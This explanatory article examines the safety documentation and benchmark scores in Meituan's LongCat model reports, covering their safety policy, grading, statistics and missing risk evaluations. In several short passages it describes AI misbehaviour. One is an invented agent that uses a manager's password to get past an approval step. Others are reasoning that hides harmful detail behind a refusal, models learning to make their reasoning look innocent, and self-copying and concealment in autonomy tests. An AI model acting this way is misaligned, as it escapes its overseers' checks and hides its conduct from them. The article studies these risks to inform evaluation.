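# Safety documentation and evaluations in Meituan's LongCat technical reports

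## What are the LongCat models, and how does Meituan say it made them safe?

LongCat is a family of large language models developed by Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to write, converse and carry out tasks. According to The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, the LongCat team dates from 2023, and Meituan has used the team's models in in-app assistants that recommend restaurants and hotels and order food.

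The LongCat models are open-weight, which means Meituan publishes their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Meituan cannot filter what a downloaded model writes on someone else's computer, so any caution the model shows there has to come from its training, and a skilled user can train that caution away. Outsiders can judge the models' safety by testing them directly or by reading what Meituan has published about their training and testing.

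The main language models are:

- LongCat-Flash-Chat, 1 September 2025. This was Meituan's first release, with 560 billion parameters, of which only a small share work on any one piece of text. Caixin's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025) notes that it has no reasoning features: it answers directly.
- LongCat-Flash-Thinking, September 2025. This is a reasoning model of the same size, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.
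- LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, January 2026. *Meituan launches its first open-source "rethinking" model* (2026) presents it as an upgrade for search and tool use. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), the developers name interaction with external environments as the key to further progress.
- LongCat-2.0, June 2026. Meituan announced this model of 1.6 trillion parameters on 30 June and released the parameters on 6 July. It trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026).
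- LongCat-2.5, November 2026. TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) dates the launch to 2 November and lists stronger coding and visual understanding. The parameters followed on 10 November.

秦 (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*, reports that the newest model, LongCat-2.5, has benchmark results mostly between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, two closed models from the American company Anthropic. The same article quotes Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, who told investors in August 2026 that the company's models would support its main business. Others can use LongCat-2.5 for different purposes, because its licence permits commercial use and further training without separate permission (钛媒体, *美团LongCat-2.5开源*).

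### The documents, and what "safety" means in them

A technical report is a developer's paper on how it built a model and how the model scored. A model card is the short description on the page where people download the model. The card for Meituan's *LongCat Flash Chat* covers the architecture and performance in a few paragraphs and refers readers to the technical report for the rest. Western laboratories usually also publish a system card, a longer document on a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. Engineers are the main audience of a technical report, so a short safety passage there is weaker evidence of neglect than it would be in a system card.

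The word "safety" also covers three different concerns. Content safety is about whether a model responds acceptably when someone asks for harmful, illegal, false or private material, such as instructions for breaking into a company's computer network. Over-refusal, such as declining to answer a harmless question about network passwords, is also a content safety failure. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could materially help with the break-in, including for a user who has trained the refusals away. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, while doing legitimate maintenance on the network, it might give itself access that nobody had asked it to take.

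Evidence on one of these matters is not evidence on the others, because a model that refuses every request for a break-in may still be able to carry one out.

### The content safety policy for LongCat-Flash

The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes the safety training of LongCat-Flash-Chat in one paragraph of about 125 words. The paragraph is in section 4.3, next to paragraphs on following instructions and handling long documents. This section covers part of post-training, the training that comes after a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it answers and acts.

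Meituan developed a content safety policy, in line with internal guidelines, that sorts queries into more than 40 categories. The policy has five response types: comply, comply with guideline, soft refuse, soft refuse with guideline, and hard refuse. Meituan does not define these types where it describes the policy. "With guideline" could mean that the answer includes guidance for the user, such as a warning or a referral, or that it follows a special instruction for that category.

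The team then used the policy to produce training examples in two stages. In the first, it gathered queries from four sources: general text collections, Meituan's internal reports on business risks, government question-and-answer material (which may relate to Chinese content rules), and hostile questions that a language model wrote to provoke bad answers. Software sorted the queries into categories, and people checked the labels. In the second stage, the team matched each query to a response type and generated an answer of that type. People evaluated the answers before the team used them as examples for the model to imitate.

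This is an invented example of how the process might work, and the category, response type and reply are illustrations, not Meituan's. Suppose a customer writes that a courier dropped a glove at the door, and asks for the courier's home address to return it. Software labels the query as a request for a private person's address, and a human checker agrees. The policy might pair that category with "soft refuse with guideline". A model drafts a reply saying that it cannot help find the address, but that the delivery app's customer service can return the glove. A human evaluator approves the draft, and the query and reply become one training example, which LongCat-Flash uses to learn to answer similar queries in a similar way.

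If the software had classified the same query as lost property, and the checker had not corrected it, the model might have been trained to help find the address. The training therefore depends heavily on how the categories are defined, but the report does not include the policy's text. Readers cannot tell which subjects the 40-odd categories cover, which categories lead to a hard refusal, or how the team handled political questions.

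The paragraph also doesn't give the number of safety queries, the share from each source, or the proportion of labels that people checked or corrected. The report is more specific about training in the use of software tools, for which it gives the number of subject domains (40), applications (1,600) and simulated tools (80,000).

### What Meituan took from OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Meituan writes that it based the policy on the framework that Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted to train models to follow a detailed safety policy without collecting large amounts of human judgement. They had found that human annotators fill the gaps in vague instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers that gave users in distress an American suicide hotline number, which doesn't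 help people in other countries.

Meituan's framework begins with two policies. A content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types. A hard refusal briefly apologises and says the model cannot help. A soft refusal declines with more care. For example, if someone asks about methods of self-harm, the model should also acknowledge their emotional state. The third response type is to comply. Some categories are specifically for borderline but harmless requests, such as classifying a hateful text, so that the model does not learn to refuse them.

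This mapping from category to response type is the part Meituan visibly adopted. Meituan extended the scheme to more than 40 categories and added two "guideline" response types, for a total of five.

Mu and colleagues' main contribution lies in the next step, where they turn the rules into a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The researchers broke the desired behaviour into simple yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. For a prompt *p* and an answer *c*, the total reward is

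R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

Here R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a feature of the answer, usually one of the grader's probabilities, and each wᵢ is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights on artificial examples of good, flawed and unacceptable answers. For every pair of answers, the fitting procedure penalises the weights unless the better answer outscores the worse by at least one point.

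In a blind comparison, human evaluators assessed the resulting model and one trained on conventional human safety annotations. The resulting model avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of cases and over-refusal in 97.0%. The model trained on human annotations avoided disallowed content in every case, but avoided over-refusal in only 84.7%.

In its safety paragraph, Meituan describes examples for the model to imitate but does not mention such a reward. Mu and colleagues also used examples of this kind, fine-tuning their model on the ideal answers from their artificial data before reinforcement learning began. They tested a variant that kept this fine-tuning but left the rules out of the reward. It was moderately safer than a model trained with no safety data, but less safe than one trained with the full method. This variant is the closest in the paper to what Meituan describes.

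The OpenAI results depend on a step that Meituan does not report, so they can't be assumed to apply to LongCat-Flash. Still, the omission doesn't show that LongCat-Flash has the weaker kind of safety. The OpenAI experiment used other models and a narrower policy, and Meituan had people evaluate the answers, which may have made for better examples. Meituan may also have used safety rewards that it left out of the paragraph.

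The OpenAI paper also includes two useful kinds of evidence that Meituan does not provide. First, it checks its automated judgements against human labels. The largest grader agreed with those labels 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%, so accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of labelling model. Meituan gives no accuracy figure for its own labelling software. Second, the OpenAI paper compares models with and without the safety training. Meituan publishes safety scores for the finished LongCat-Flash-Chat but not for a version that skipped its safety training, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much the policy contributed.

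### Keeping safety through the training of a reasoning model

With LongCat-Flash-Thinking, Meituan also had to preserve safe behaviour through heavy training on other things. According to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), the reasoning model was built from LongCat-Flash-Base, the model before the chat version's post-training. It therefore did not directly inherit the parameters shaped by the safety examples. Some of the caution may have carried over indirectly, because LongCat-Flash-Chat wrote most of the candidate answers for the general part of the new model's fine-tuning data, which the team says covers science and mathematics, code, logic and general questions.

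The team then used reinforcement learning. It had found that training on several subjects at once made learning unstable, so it trained a separate copy of the model for each of three areas: science and mathematics, code, and agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. It calls these copies experts, but each is a whole model, unlike the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, which are components of a single network. To merge the copies, the team subtracted the starting model's parameters from each expert's to find what training had changed. It scaled the three sets of changes to comparable size and dropped some changes at random as redundant. Where the experts had moved a parameter in opposite directions, it discarded the change in the minority direction. It then combined the remaining changes in one model.

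This process could weaken safe behaviour in at least two ways. None of the three experts specialised in safety, and merging them can disturb behaviour that none was trained to preserve. The team also removed a standard reinforcement learning penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. It did this to allow larger updates, which leave more room for unrelated behaviour to change. Meituan reports no measurement of whether such changes occurred.

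The team evidently saw the risk, since it added a final stage of general reinforcement learning to "prevent any regression of core competencies like safety after fusion". For this stage it collected open-source and synthetic queries, removed near-duplicates, and kept those that were challenging and of high quality. Its account does not give the number or share of safety queries, or the model's safety scores before and after the stage. The results published for the merged model at that point cover mathematics, coding and agentic tasks. The finished model scored well on Meituan's own safety test, which the team credits to its safety alignment, but that score alone does not show whether the final stage repaired a great deal of damage or had none to repair.

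The method for computing the reward in this stage depended on the task. For tasks with a checkable answer, Meituan either ran the code or used a model to compare the response with a reference solution. For tasks without one, such as creative writing, it trained a reward model on preferences annotated jointly by humans and AI models. This reward model is given only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Meituan does not specify which method scored the safety queries, but the reward model is the most likely candidate because a good refusal rarely has a single correct wording to check against.

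If so, the training put no direct pressure on the reasoning. A model could work through harmful details in its intermediate steps, end with a polite refusal, and receive the full reward. This is a practical concern with an open-weight model because its users can read every step. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving the reasoning out of the reward. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn only to make its reasoning look innocent, and its developers then lose a useful view of what it is doing. Meituan does not discuss this trade-off in its description of the reward model.

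### LongCat-2.0

The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* does not describe any safety training. Meituan credits "dedicated post-training" for the model's strength in coding and agentic work, but does not say on the card whether it again merged separately trained experts, or whether any expert covered safety. The card reports results for coding, search, office-type tasks, instruction following, writing, mathematics and science, but no safety scores. It also refers readers to a company blog for further technical detail, so the omission does not establish that Meituan skipped safety training or published nothing about it elsewhere.

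The card has a short section on responsible use, where Meituan cautions that it has not comprehensively evaluated the model for every possible application. Meituan says developers should check for themselves how accurate, safe and fair the model is before they use it for anything sensitive or risky, and that developers and their users are responsible for complying with laws on data protection, privacy and content safety.

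## What do LongCat's safety scores measure, and what do they show?

Meituan published safety scores for LongCat-Flash-Chat and LongCat-Flash-Thinking in their technical reports of September 2025. Both sets of scores come from a test that Meituan built itself. In the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, the team divides the test into four categories and gives examples of what each covers:

- Harmful: violence, hate speech, insults, harassment and bullying, self-harm and suicide, and adult content.
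- Criminal: illegal activities, violations involving minors, terrorism and extreme violence.
- Misinformation: false or misleading information, unsafe practices, and hallucination, which is a model's tendency to make things up.
- Privacy: privacy violations and infringement.

For each category, the team wrote what it calls "a sufficient number" of private test queries. People then reviewed the queries to check their quality and category. Because the queries are private, other developers can't train their models on them, but nobody outside Meituan can rerun the test or see what a failure looks like.

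The scores are hard to interpret. In the first report, Meituan specifies a metric for every other group of benchmarks but not for safety. In *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, it names "accuracy" as the metric, but it does not define a correct answer to a harmful request, such as a request to write an insulting message about a colleague. An answer might count as correct if it contains nothing harmful, if the model refuses, or if it matches the response type that Meituan's content safety policy assigns to the query. Meituan describes the reasoning model's result as strong performance "in refusing to answer harmful or unethical queries", which suggests that refusals count heavily towards the score.

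### The two sets of scores

Meituan compared LongCat-Flash-Chat with other models that were also answering directly. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Harmful | Criminal | Misinformation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 83.98 | 91.24 | 81.72 | 93.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.79 | 87.83 | 83.17 | 98.80 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | 80.82 | 89.13 | 77.76 | 98.80 |
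| Kimi-K2 | 53.91 | 77.19 | 42.68 | 96.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.19 | 81.58 | 45.49 | 98.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.56 | 87.58 | 54.91 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has scores on the other benchmarks in the report but none for safety, and Meituan does not explain the gap.

In its summary, Meituan credits LongCat-Flash with "outstanding capability in identifying and mitigating risks" and singles out the Harmful and Criminal categories. The model had the highest score in both, beating DeepSeek-V3.1 by 1.19 points on Harmful and Qwen3 by 2.11 points on Criminal. Meituan doesn't mention there that LongCat-Flash trailed DeepSeek-V3.1 on Misinformation and had the lowest Privacy score of the six scored models. Overall, LongCat-Flash was near the top on Meituan's test but not clearly first, since DeepSeek-V3.1 has the higher average if the four categories count equally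 (88.15 against 87.73).

The second report compares reasoning models:

| Model | Harmful | Criminal | Misinformation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 93.7 | 97.1 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 79.2 | 89.7 | 81.1 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (2507) | 84.3 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 70.4 | 88.8 | 67.1 | 97.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 64.8 | 85.7 | 42.7 | 100.0 |
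| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 56.8 | 87.3 | 41.9 | 98.8 |

Here Meituan claims the best overall performance for LongCat-Flash-Thinking, and the table supports the claim. The model leads three categories, two by wide margins, and its average of 95.7 is about six points above Qwen3's. Meituan also writes that the model is consistently strong across all the categories, but lists only the three it leads. On Privacy, LongCat-Flash-Thinking tied with GPT-5-Thinking for third, behind Qwen3 and o3, which both scored 100.

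LongCat's scores rose by 5 to 11 points from the first report to the second. DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in both reports' tables, without its reasoning mode in the first and with it in the second, and none of its scores changed by more than 4 points. So the test probably did not become much easier, and most of LongCat's rise probably came from its training.

That training could have made the model safer in general, or taught it to answer more as Meituan prefers. Meituan wrote the safety policy, the training examples and the test. It says it kept test data out of the reasoning model's fine-tuning data, so the model should not have memorised the queries at that stage. But the model could still have learned Meituan's particular way of judging answers, which other developers' models had no opportunity to learn.

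### How many queries separate the models?

Some of the gaps in the first table may come down to a handful of queries. Meituan does not publish the size of the test, but the Privacy scores give a clue. They take only four values, and if Meituan marked each answer simply right or wrong, a set of 83 queries would produce all of them:

- 78/83 = 93.98%
- 80/83 = 96.39%
- 82/83 = 98.80%
- 83/83 = 100%

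No set of fewer than 83 queries fits the scores. Multiples of 83 also fit, but only by coincidence. With 166 queries, all six models would have had to miss an even number, and the chance of that is about one in 64 if odd and even numbers are equally likely. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the first report used 83 queries, though the report does not give the number.

The count of 83 does not fit the second report's scores, since no whole number of correct answers out of 83 gives DeepSeek's 96.2% or Gemini's 95.0%. Meituan may have changed the queries, averaged several runs, or left out some answers from certain models. For example, 76 correct answers out of 80 would give 95.0%.

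If the first set did have 83 queries, LongCat-Flash missed five and Claude Sonnet 4 missed none. An exact paired test can show how easily chance could produce such a gap. It uses only the queries on which one model passed and the other failed. There are five of these, and all five favour Claude. If the two models were really equally good, each would be as likely to favour LongCat as Claude, like a coin toss. The probability that all five fall on the same side, whichever side that is, is

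p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this gap narrowly falls short. The gaps to DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, which each missed one query, are further from significance, with p at least 0.125. LongCat's last place on Privacy is a reason to test it further, but not good evidence that it handles private information worse than the others. This conclusion depends on the inferred number of queries. With 166 queries and ten misses, p would be about 0.002, and the gap to Claude would be hard to attribute to chance.

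The same caution applies to LongCat-Flash's 1.19-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 on Harmful. If the two models' pass/fail results differed on a tenth of the queries, the Harmful set would need roughly 2,700 queries for this lead to be statistically significant. Chance is much less likely to explain the largest gaps in the second table. Even on a set of only 83 queries, the 37-point gap between LongCat-Flash-Thinking and GPT-5-Thinking on Harmful would be about 31 queries.

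### Why did the Western models score so low?

GPT-5-Thinking's score of 56.8 on the Harmful category could mean that it gave harmful help in more than 40% of cases, or that Meituan marked many safe answers as wrong because they did not follow its policy.

Public test results make the first explanation plausible for Gemini but not for GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has collected scores from Stanford University's HELM project, which runs many models through the same benchmarks. The institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65. On the content safety section of a second Stanford benchmark, GPT-5 scored 0.83, the non-reasoning Qwen3-235B 0.81, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.73, according to the institute's *Indicator Stanfords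 HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). GPT-5 was level with Qwen3 or slightly ahead on that section, but on Meituan's Harmful category GPT-5-Thinking trailed the reasoning version of Qwen3 by 27.5 points.

The pattern across Meituan's categories also fits the second explanation better. GPT-5-Thinking scores 51 points below LongCat-Flash-Thinking on Misinformation, 37 below on Harmful and 10 below on Criminal, and the two are level on Privacy. A model generally willing to help with harm should also do badly on criminal requests. Developers probably agree more about terrorism than about when satire, rumour or doubtful health advice becomes unacceptable, so differences between their policies should be largest in the categories where GPT-5-Thinking scored lowest.

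A model trained like GPT-5, for example, could lose marks for a safe answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls "safe completions", in which it judges the safety of the model's answers instead of training the model to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, so it may answer in part, keep to general information or offer a safer alternative.

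Suppose a teacher asks for a fake news story about a bank collapse, to use in a lesson on misinformation. (This query is invented because Meituan's are private.) A model trained on safe completions might write a short story about a bank that doesn't exist, label it as fiction and point out the tricks it uses. A grader who asks whether the answer could mislead anyone would probably pass it, but one whose policy requires refusing every request to fabricate financial news would fail it.

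Safe completions cannot be the main cause of the low Western scores, though. OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5, after releasing o3, yet o3 scored about the same as GPT-5-Thinking on Misinformation (42.7 against 41.9). GPT-5-Thinking scored eight points lower than o3 on Harmful, as one would expect if Meituan penalised partial help, but slightly higher on Criminal. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost most of their marks on Harmful and Misinformation, so a broader difference in policy could explain the low scores of all these models.

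This difference is not simply between Chinese and Western models. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the lowest score in three of the four categories in the first table, and its Misinformation score of 42.68 was below GPT-4.1's.

Political restrictions may also have raised some Chinese models' scores on Misinformation. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often models comply with requests to write material for influence operations. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later model than the one Meituan tested, complied with 96% of requests built on benign claims but only 18% of those built on claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the benign requests and 83% of the China-critical ones. A low overall compliance rate can therefore reflect avoidance of a topic as well as recognition of harm. Meituan's training queries included government question-and-answer material, but Meituan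 does not say whether its test includes political queries, so any effect on the scores is unconfirmed. The Misinformation scores are also hard to interpret because Meituan's first report lists hallucination under that category, and hallucination is a failure of knowledge more than of caution.

Differences in policy probably explain much of GPT-5-Thinking's low score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro may actually be more willing to help with harmful requests. Meituan's reports don't give enough information to check either explanation. That would require at least a sample of the queries, answers and marking rules.

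### What Meituan does not disclose about the test

The number of queries and their language are both missing from the reported results. The language matters because models can behave differently in Chinese and English, and a test written mainly in Chinese might favour Chinese developers. By contrast, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an independent comparison, covers 18 languages.

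Meituan also does not say whether people or a language model marked the answers, or how accurate the marking was. For mathematics, by contrast, it checked three automatic graders against human-labelled answers and reported accuracies of 80.9%, 94.0% and 98.8%. If the safety marking was only as accurate as the weakest of these graders, its errors could easily be larger than a lead of one or two points.

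It is also unclear how Meituan scored blocked replies. For the first report, it tested closed models through their developers' own online services. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, notes that such services sometimes return an empty reply or a safety flag instead of text from the model. Open-weight models and most OpenAI models never did so in that study. Meituan could have counted an empty reply as a correct refusal or a failure, or left it out. Such replies might explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash has no safety scores, but Meituan does not say.

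The scores also leave out three things that matter in practice:

- Over-refusal. If every query in the test calls for a refusal, a model that refuses everything would score 100. Meituan's policy has categories in which the model should comply, so the test may include harmless queries, but there is no separate score for them, as there was in the OpenAI experiment behind the policy.
- Resistance to adversarial prompts, in which a user disguises a harmful request or argues the model out of refusing. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, applied a public test with 31 such methods. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it reports that only 40% of models scored above 80, and that only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. Meituan used hostile queries in training but publishes no comparable result.
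- Safety when using tools. Meituan promotes LongCat for agentic work and built its own benchmark for it, VitaBench, whose tasks offer more than 30 tools on average and can run to over 60 rounds of interaction. The published VitaBench scores measure whether the model completes the task. They do not show whether it would refuse a harmful task or avoid a harmful step along the way.

Meituan may have measured all of these internally, but it has published little about them since. The text evaluation in the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which covers a related model, has no safety category.

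### Independent tests

Outside testers could answer many of these questions, but several prominent comparisons do not include LongCat. In August 2026, the American networking company Cisco listed more than 100 models on its public safety leaderboard, including ones from DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, but none from Meituan. Concordia AI's summary of its findings does not mention LongCat either, and the Stanford scores collected by the Future of Life Institute cover eight other companies.

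One independent study includes a Meituan model, but it tests political censorship, not the wider range of harms in Meituan's categories. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, screened 46 models from 28 developers and got usable data from 38 of the models. Each model received 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 32 matching prompts on other subjects. For example, a question about the Tiananmen Square killings was matched with one about the shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. If a model censors its answers to the sensitive prompts more often than its answers to the matching ones, it is applying a political rule rather than a general caution about violence or protest.

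Meituan's model censored the sensitive prompts 21 percentage points more often than their counterparts. This was the fourth-largest gap, behind Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B (74 points each) and Amazon's Nova (38). DeepSeek-V3.1's gap was between 10 and 20 points, and 29 of the 38 models had gaps within 10 points of zero. Frank's summary of the screen names only the developer, so it is unclear which LongCat model was tested.

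With 32 prompts of each kind, a gap of 21 points is about seven prompts. Frank's results for other models changed sharply between rounds. Kimi-K2's gap fell from 88 points in a first round, with eight prompts of each kind, to 9 in the larger round, and an older DeepSeek model's fell from 75 to −3. Meituan's figure comes from the larger round but is still a modest effect in a small sample. It suggests that at least one LongCat model treats Chinese political subjects as a special case. That makes it more likely that Meituan's policy has political rules, and that another developer's model could score lower for breaking them if the safety test covers the same subjects.

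## Has Meituan reported any assessment of dangerous capabilities or frontier risk?

The main text of the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* and the LongCat-2.0 model card contain no dangerous-capability evaluation. Neither document contains a frontier-risk assessment, which is a developer's judgement of whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. The safety scores in the two September 2025 reports cover only content safety.

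The table also includes LongCat-Image, an image model, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that researches and writes long reports with citations. "None" applies only to the document named, because Meituan may have run tests that it published elsewhere or not at all. "Unclear" means the available evidence does not settle the question.

| Document | Safety training described | Content safety scores | Dangerous-capability tests | Misalignment tests |
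|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not in its safety test | Not in its safety test |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking report, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not in its safety test | Not in its safety test |
| LongCat-Flash-Omni report, 2025 | Unclear | None in text evaluation | Unclear | Unclear |
| LongCat-Image | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, January 2026 (main text) | None | None | None | None |
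| LongCat-2.0 model card, 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| LongCat-2.5 launch material, November 2026 | Unclear | None in launch benchmarks | None in launch benchmarks | Unclear |

### The missing safety scores

Meituan has published no safety scores since September 2025, at least in the documents whose results are known. In the 2601 report, the team evaluates mathematical reasoning, agentic search, agentic tool use, general reasoning and coding. None of the 22 rows in the report's main results table is on safety. The LongCat-2.0 card lists ten benchmarks but no safety scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the newer models would match LongCat-Flash-Thinking's high scores on Meituan's own safety test.

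Model cards are short, so an omission from one means little. Length is a less likely explanation for an omission from the 2601 report, which runs to more than 20 pages and covers training in detail. The team merged separately trained experts, as it did for the first reasoning model, but this time the main text does not mention a final stage to protect safety after the merge, though the team may still have used one.

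The training gave the model much more practice at acting on its own. The team built over 10,000 simulated environments in more than 20 subject areas, and up to 32,000 copies could run at once. In the coding environments, the model could edit files and run commands. The team relied mainly on rewards for the outcome of a task. Such rewards can teach a model to take forbidden steps to reach the right result, unless the scoring also penalises those steps. The team does not say whether its scoring did, so a misalignment test would have been particularly useful.

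There is some evidence that LongCat-2.0 received safety training, although its card describes none. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* describes three groups of specialist models, for agentic work, reasoning and interaction. The interaction specialists covered instruction following, alignment, suppressing made-up answers, and safety behaviour with clear limits that did not sacrifice usefulness. Meituan then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to make them more like what its teachers would have written.

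If this account is right, safety had a more definite role in training LongCat-2.0 than in training the first reasoning model, which had no safety specialist among its three experts. But the account is second-hand and includes no safety data or results.

LongCat-2.0 also has less documentation than its predecessors. Rama Adi Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0: inside Meituan's 1.6T open-weight model*, found a launch post but no technical report. When Nugraha wrote in August, Meituan had not replied to a 5 July public request for a full paper. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the launch post by the browser company Tabbit, covers the model's architecture, training and deployment but lists no safety tests.

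### Why the "noise" tests measure reliability

One set of tests in the 2601 report could be mistaken for safety tests. The team wanted the model to handle imperfect conditions, which it calls noise. These include instruction noise, which comes from ambiguous or unpredictable users, and tool noise, which comes from software that fails, responds inconsistently or returns incomplete results.

During reinforcement learning, the team started with mild noise and made it harder as the model improved. It then compared this model with one trained without noise. Both took two benchmarks, VitaBench and τ²-Bench, in which a model uses tools to complete tasks for a simulated user. The scores are average percentages over four attempts:

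| Benchmark | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with noise | 62.2 | 67.1 |

The team defines robustness as the gap between a model's scores in perfect and imperfect conditions. Training with noise narrowed that gap from 15.3 points to 8.8 on VitaBench and from 24.9 to 21.1 on τ²-Bench. The model became more reliable, but noise still caused it to fail many tasks.

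These tests reward the model for finishing the task. The team ensured that noise never made a training task impossible, so that the rewards would not mislead the model. This is sensible for teaching persistence, but safety also depends on cases where the model should stop, such as when the task is harmful or finishing it would require exceeding the model's permissions. The noise also represents accidental faults, such as a tool returning half a result, rather than deliberate attacks, such as hidden instructions planted in a web page.

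In an invented example, an agent has to refund a customer for a cold meal. An agent that tries again after the refund tool times out is showing reliability. If the tool returns a message that refunds of this size need a manager's approval, the agent should ask for it. If it instead finds a manager's password in a file and uses it to issue the refund, a test that checks only whether the customer got the money would count this as a success. Training a model to work around obstacles could make this behaviour more likely if the model does not also learn which obstacles to respect.

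Reliability sometimes improves safety. For example, an agent that handles ambiguous instructions well is less likely to delete the wrong files.

### The "Usage Considerations"

In the "Usage Considerations" section of the LongCat-2.0 card, Meituan advises developers to assess safety themselves. The same wording appears on the card for Meituan's *LongCat Video* (2025), including a warning about the known limitations of large language models, such as uneven performance across languages, even though that model produces video. The passage is therefore a standard notice and not a finding about LongCat-2.0's risks.

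Meituan adds on the video model's card that nothing on the card restricts the terms of the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose. LongCat-2.0 has the same licence, so Meituan's advice to assess the model is not a condition of using it.

The advice is reasonable for some risks. A clinic that wants to use LongCat to answer patients' questions knows its patients and can check the answers better than Meituan can. The advice works poorly for severe misuse, because someone who downloads the model to plan an attack has no reason to assess its safety first. Most legitimate users also lack the expertise and facilities to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Meituan is better placed to commission such a test before releasing the parameters.

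### LongCat-2.5

快科技's *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026) likewise reports no safety benchmarks for LongCat-2.5. The nine it lists cover code, general tasks and visual tasks for agents. The parts of Meituan's technical blog that 秦 reports concern training speed, running costs and the model's analysis of a brand's sales and profit. A news article could easily leave out a safety section, so it remains unclear whether the blog or the model card contains one.

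Meituan does describe a relevant limit in Miaoshou (妙手), its LongCat-based assistant for restaurant chains and other merchants. According to 秦, Miaoshou uses tools and business systems within the limits that each merchant authorises. Someone who downloads LongCat-2.5 has to build such limits themselves. A published test of how often the model attempts actions beyond its permissions would help them decide how strict to make those limits.

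### What a frontier-risk assessment would contain

A developer usually begins by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that would call for stronger safeguards or a different release plan. One threshold might be that the model gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Setting the threshold before testing makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

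The developer then tests the model in the areas where it could do the most damage:

- In biology, testers can give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, and compare how well they do on a harmless task that needs similar skills.
- In cybersecurity, testers can place the model in an isolated computer network and see whether it finds weaknesses and uses them to gain control.
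- For autonomy, testers can give it long tasks without human help, such as obtaining computing power or copying itself to another machine. They can also check whether it conceals what it is doing.

The result in the biology example is often called uplift: the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. If 35% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

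Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so the developer should also test a copy with its refusals removed in this way. The developer might also train the copy on specialist material to see how far its abilities could rise. The harmful-request scores in Meituan's 2025 reports cannot replace this test, since they measure the refusals that an attacker would remove.

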